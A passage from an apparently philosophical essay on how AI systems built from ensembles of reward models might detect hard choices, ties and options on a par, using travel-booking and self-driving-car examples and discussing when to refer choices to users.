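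Equality poses a more practical difficulty. Identical tickets get identical scores, but two equally good but different hotel rooms will probably get slightly different scores from any model that learned its scores from data. If the models rank the rooms differently, the system will classify the choice as hard. It could treat small differences as ties, but then indifference would no longer be transitive. The first room could tie with the second, and the second with a third, while the first was clearly ahead of the third.

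Wang does not apply his argument about optimisation directly to language models, because he thinks they imitate a decision-maker by predicting text and don't really choose between options. This exception seems too generous. If an agent built on a language model buys the ticket, it has chosen the trip as far as the traveller is concerned. Wang himself notes that training usually combines the developers' objectives in a single reward, so training may have settled the trade-offs before she asks for anything.

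### Who belongs in the ensemble

The developer has to decide which orderings are permissible, and the verdicts depend on that decision. For example, raising the lowest permissible wildlife weight from 0.3 to 0.45 makes Australia better than South Africa instead of on a par with it. The objection that this gives developers too much power over what counts as a reasonable disagreement applies even more strongly to choosing a single weight, since a developer who does that treats every disagreement with it as a mistake.

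A survey would not solve the problem, because requiring unanimity lets any one model in the ensemble block a verdict. Suppose nine reward models rank a better-qualified woman above a man, and a tenth, trained on the choices of a prejudiced manager, ranks them the other way. The system would report a hard choice where there is none. Someone has to exclude the manager's ordering as mistaken, and the model of permissible orderings provides no test for this. Where the limits of permissibility are vague, the developer could at least check whether moving them changes a verdict.

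Disagreement may also result from errors in training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* explains that the original form of learning from human feedback used disagreement within an ensemble to measure uncertainty about the reward and to choose which comparisons to ask people about next. Suppose ten models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging an easy pair. All ten will get it right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the system will often mistake a clear case for parity. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, which would reduce this disagreement but could also make them unanimously wrong.

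More data should reduce disagreement caused by error, but it should not eliminate disagreement between permissible weightings. A developer could distinguish the two by training several models for each of several chosen weightings. If models with the same weighting disagree, the likely cause is error. If they agree with each other but not with models that use a different weighting, and both weightings are permissible, the options are probably on a par. Three weightings with five models each would require fifteen models. The method also works only if the system can score wildlife and food separately before weighing them.

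Another worry is that the orderings in the set will hardly ever agree. If every weighting is permissible, one option is better than another only when it is ahead on every objective. If each objective is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, the chance that one option is ahead on all *m* objectives is 1 in 2ᵐ⁻¹. With the self-driving car's five objectives, that is 1 in 16. Excluding extreme weightings makes agreement more common, but a very narrow range brings back the false precision that the set was meant to avoid.

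A car can't ask its passenger about fifteen of every sixteen choices. Wang accepts that handing every hard choice to people would defeat the purpose of such systems and could be dangerous. He also doesn't want the systems to resolve hard choices as people do, by revising what they care about, unless the benefits outweigh the risk that their goals will drift from ours. For quick decisions, a system could follow one permissible ordering from start to finish. This would also prevent it from making a series of trades that leaves it with a worse trip than it started with.

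A system with a set of permissible orderings behaves like one with a single complete ordering until someone corrects it. Suppose it books Australia for Ana and she asks for South Africa instead. A system that assumes there is one correct ordering has to conclude that either its own ordering or Ana's preference is mistaken, whereas a system with a set can switch to her ordering without treating the first booking as an error or trying to talk her out of the change.

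If the system only has to find unranked pairs and refer them to a person, a partial order may be enough. The system can rank a trip above the same trip without the bonus, and leave the choice between Australia and South Africa to the traveller. With added information about ties, it could avoid asking her to choose between identical tickets. The system doesn't need to tell her whether the two countries are on a par or incomparable before she decides.

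The partial order is less adequate when the system draws up a shortlist, because it does not show that a compromise like the cruise never comes first. With a set of orderings, the system could flag the cruise and show the traveller which weights favour the safari and which favour the cookery course. If she then said that she cares about balance rather than the weighted total, the developer would learn that the set lacked an ordering.
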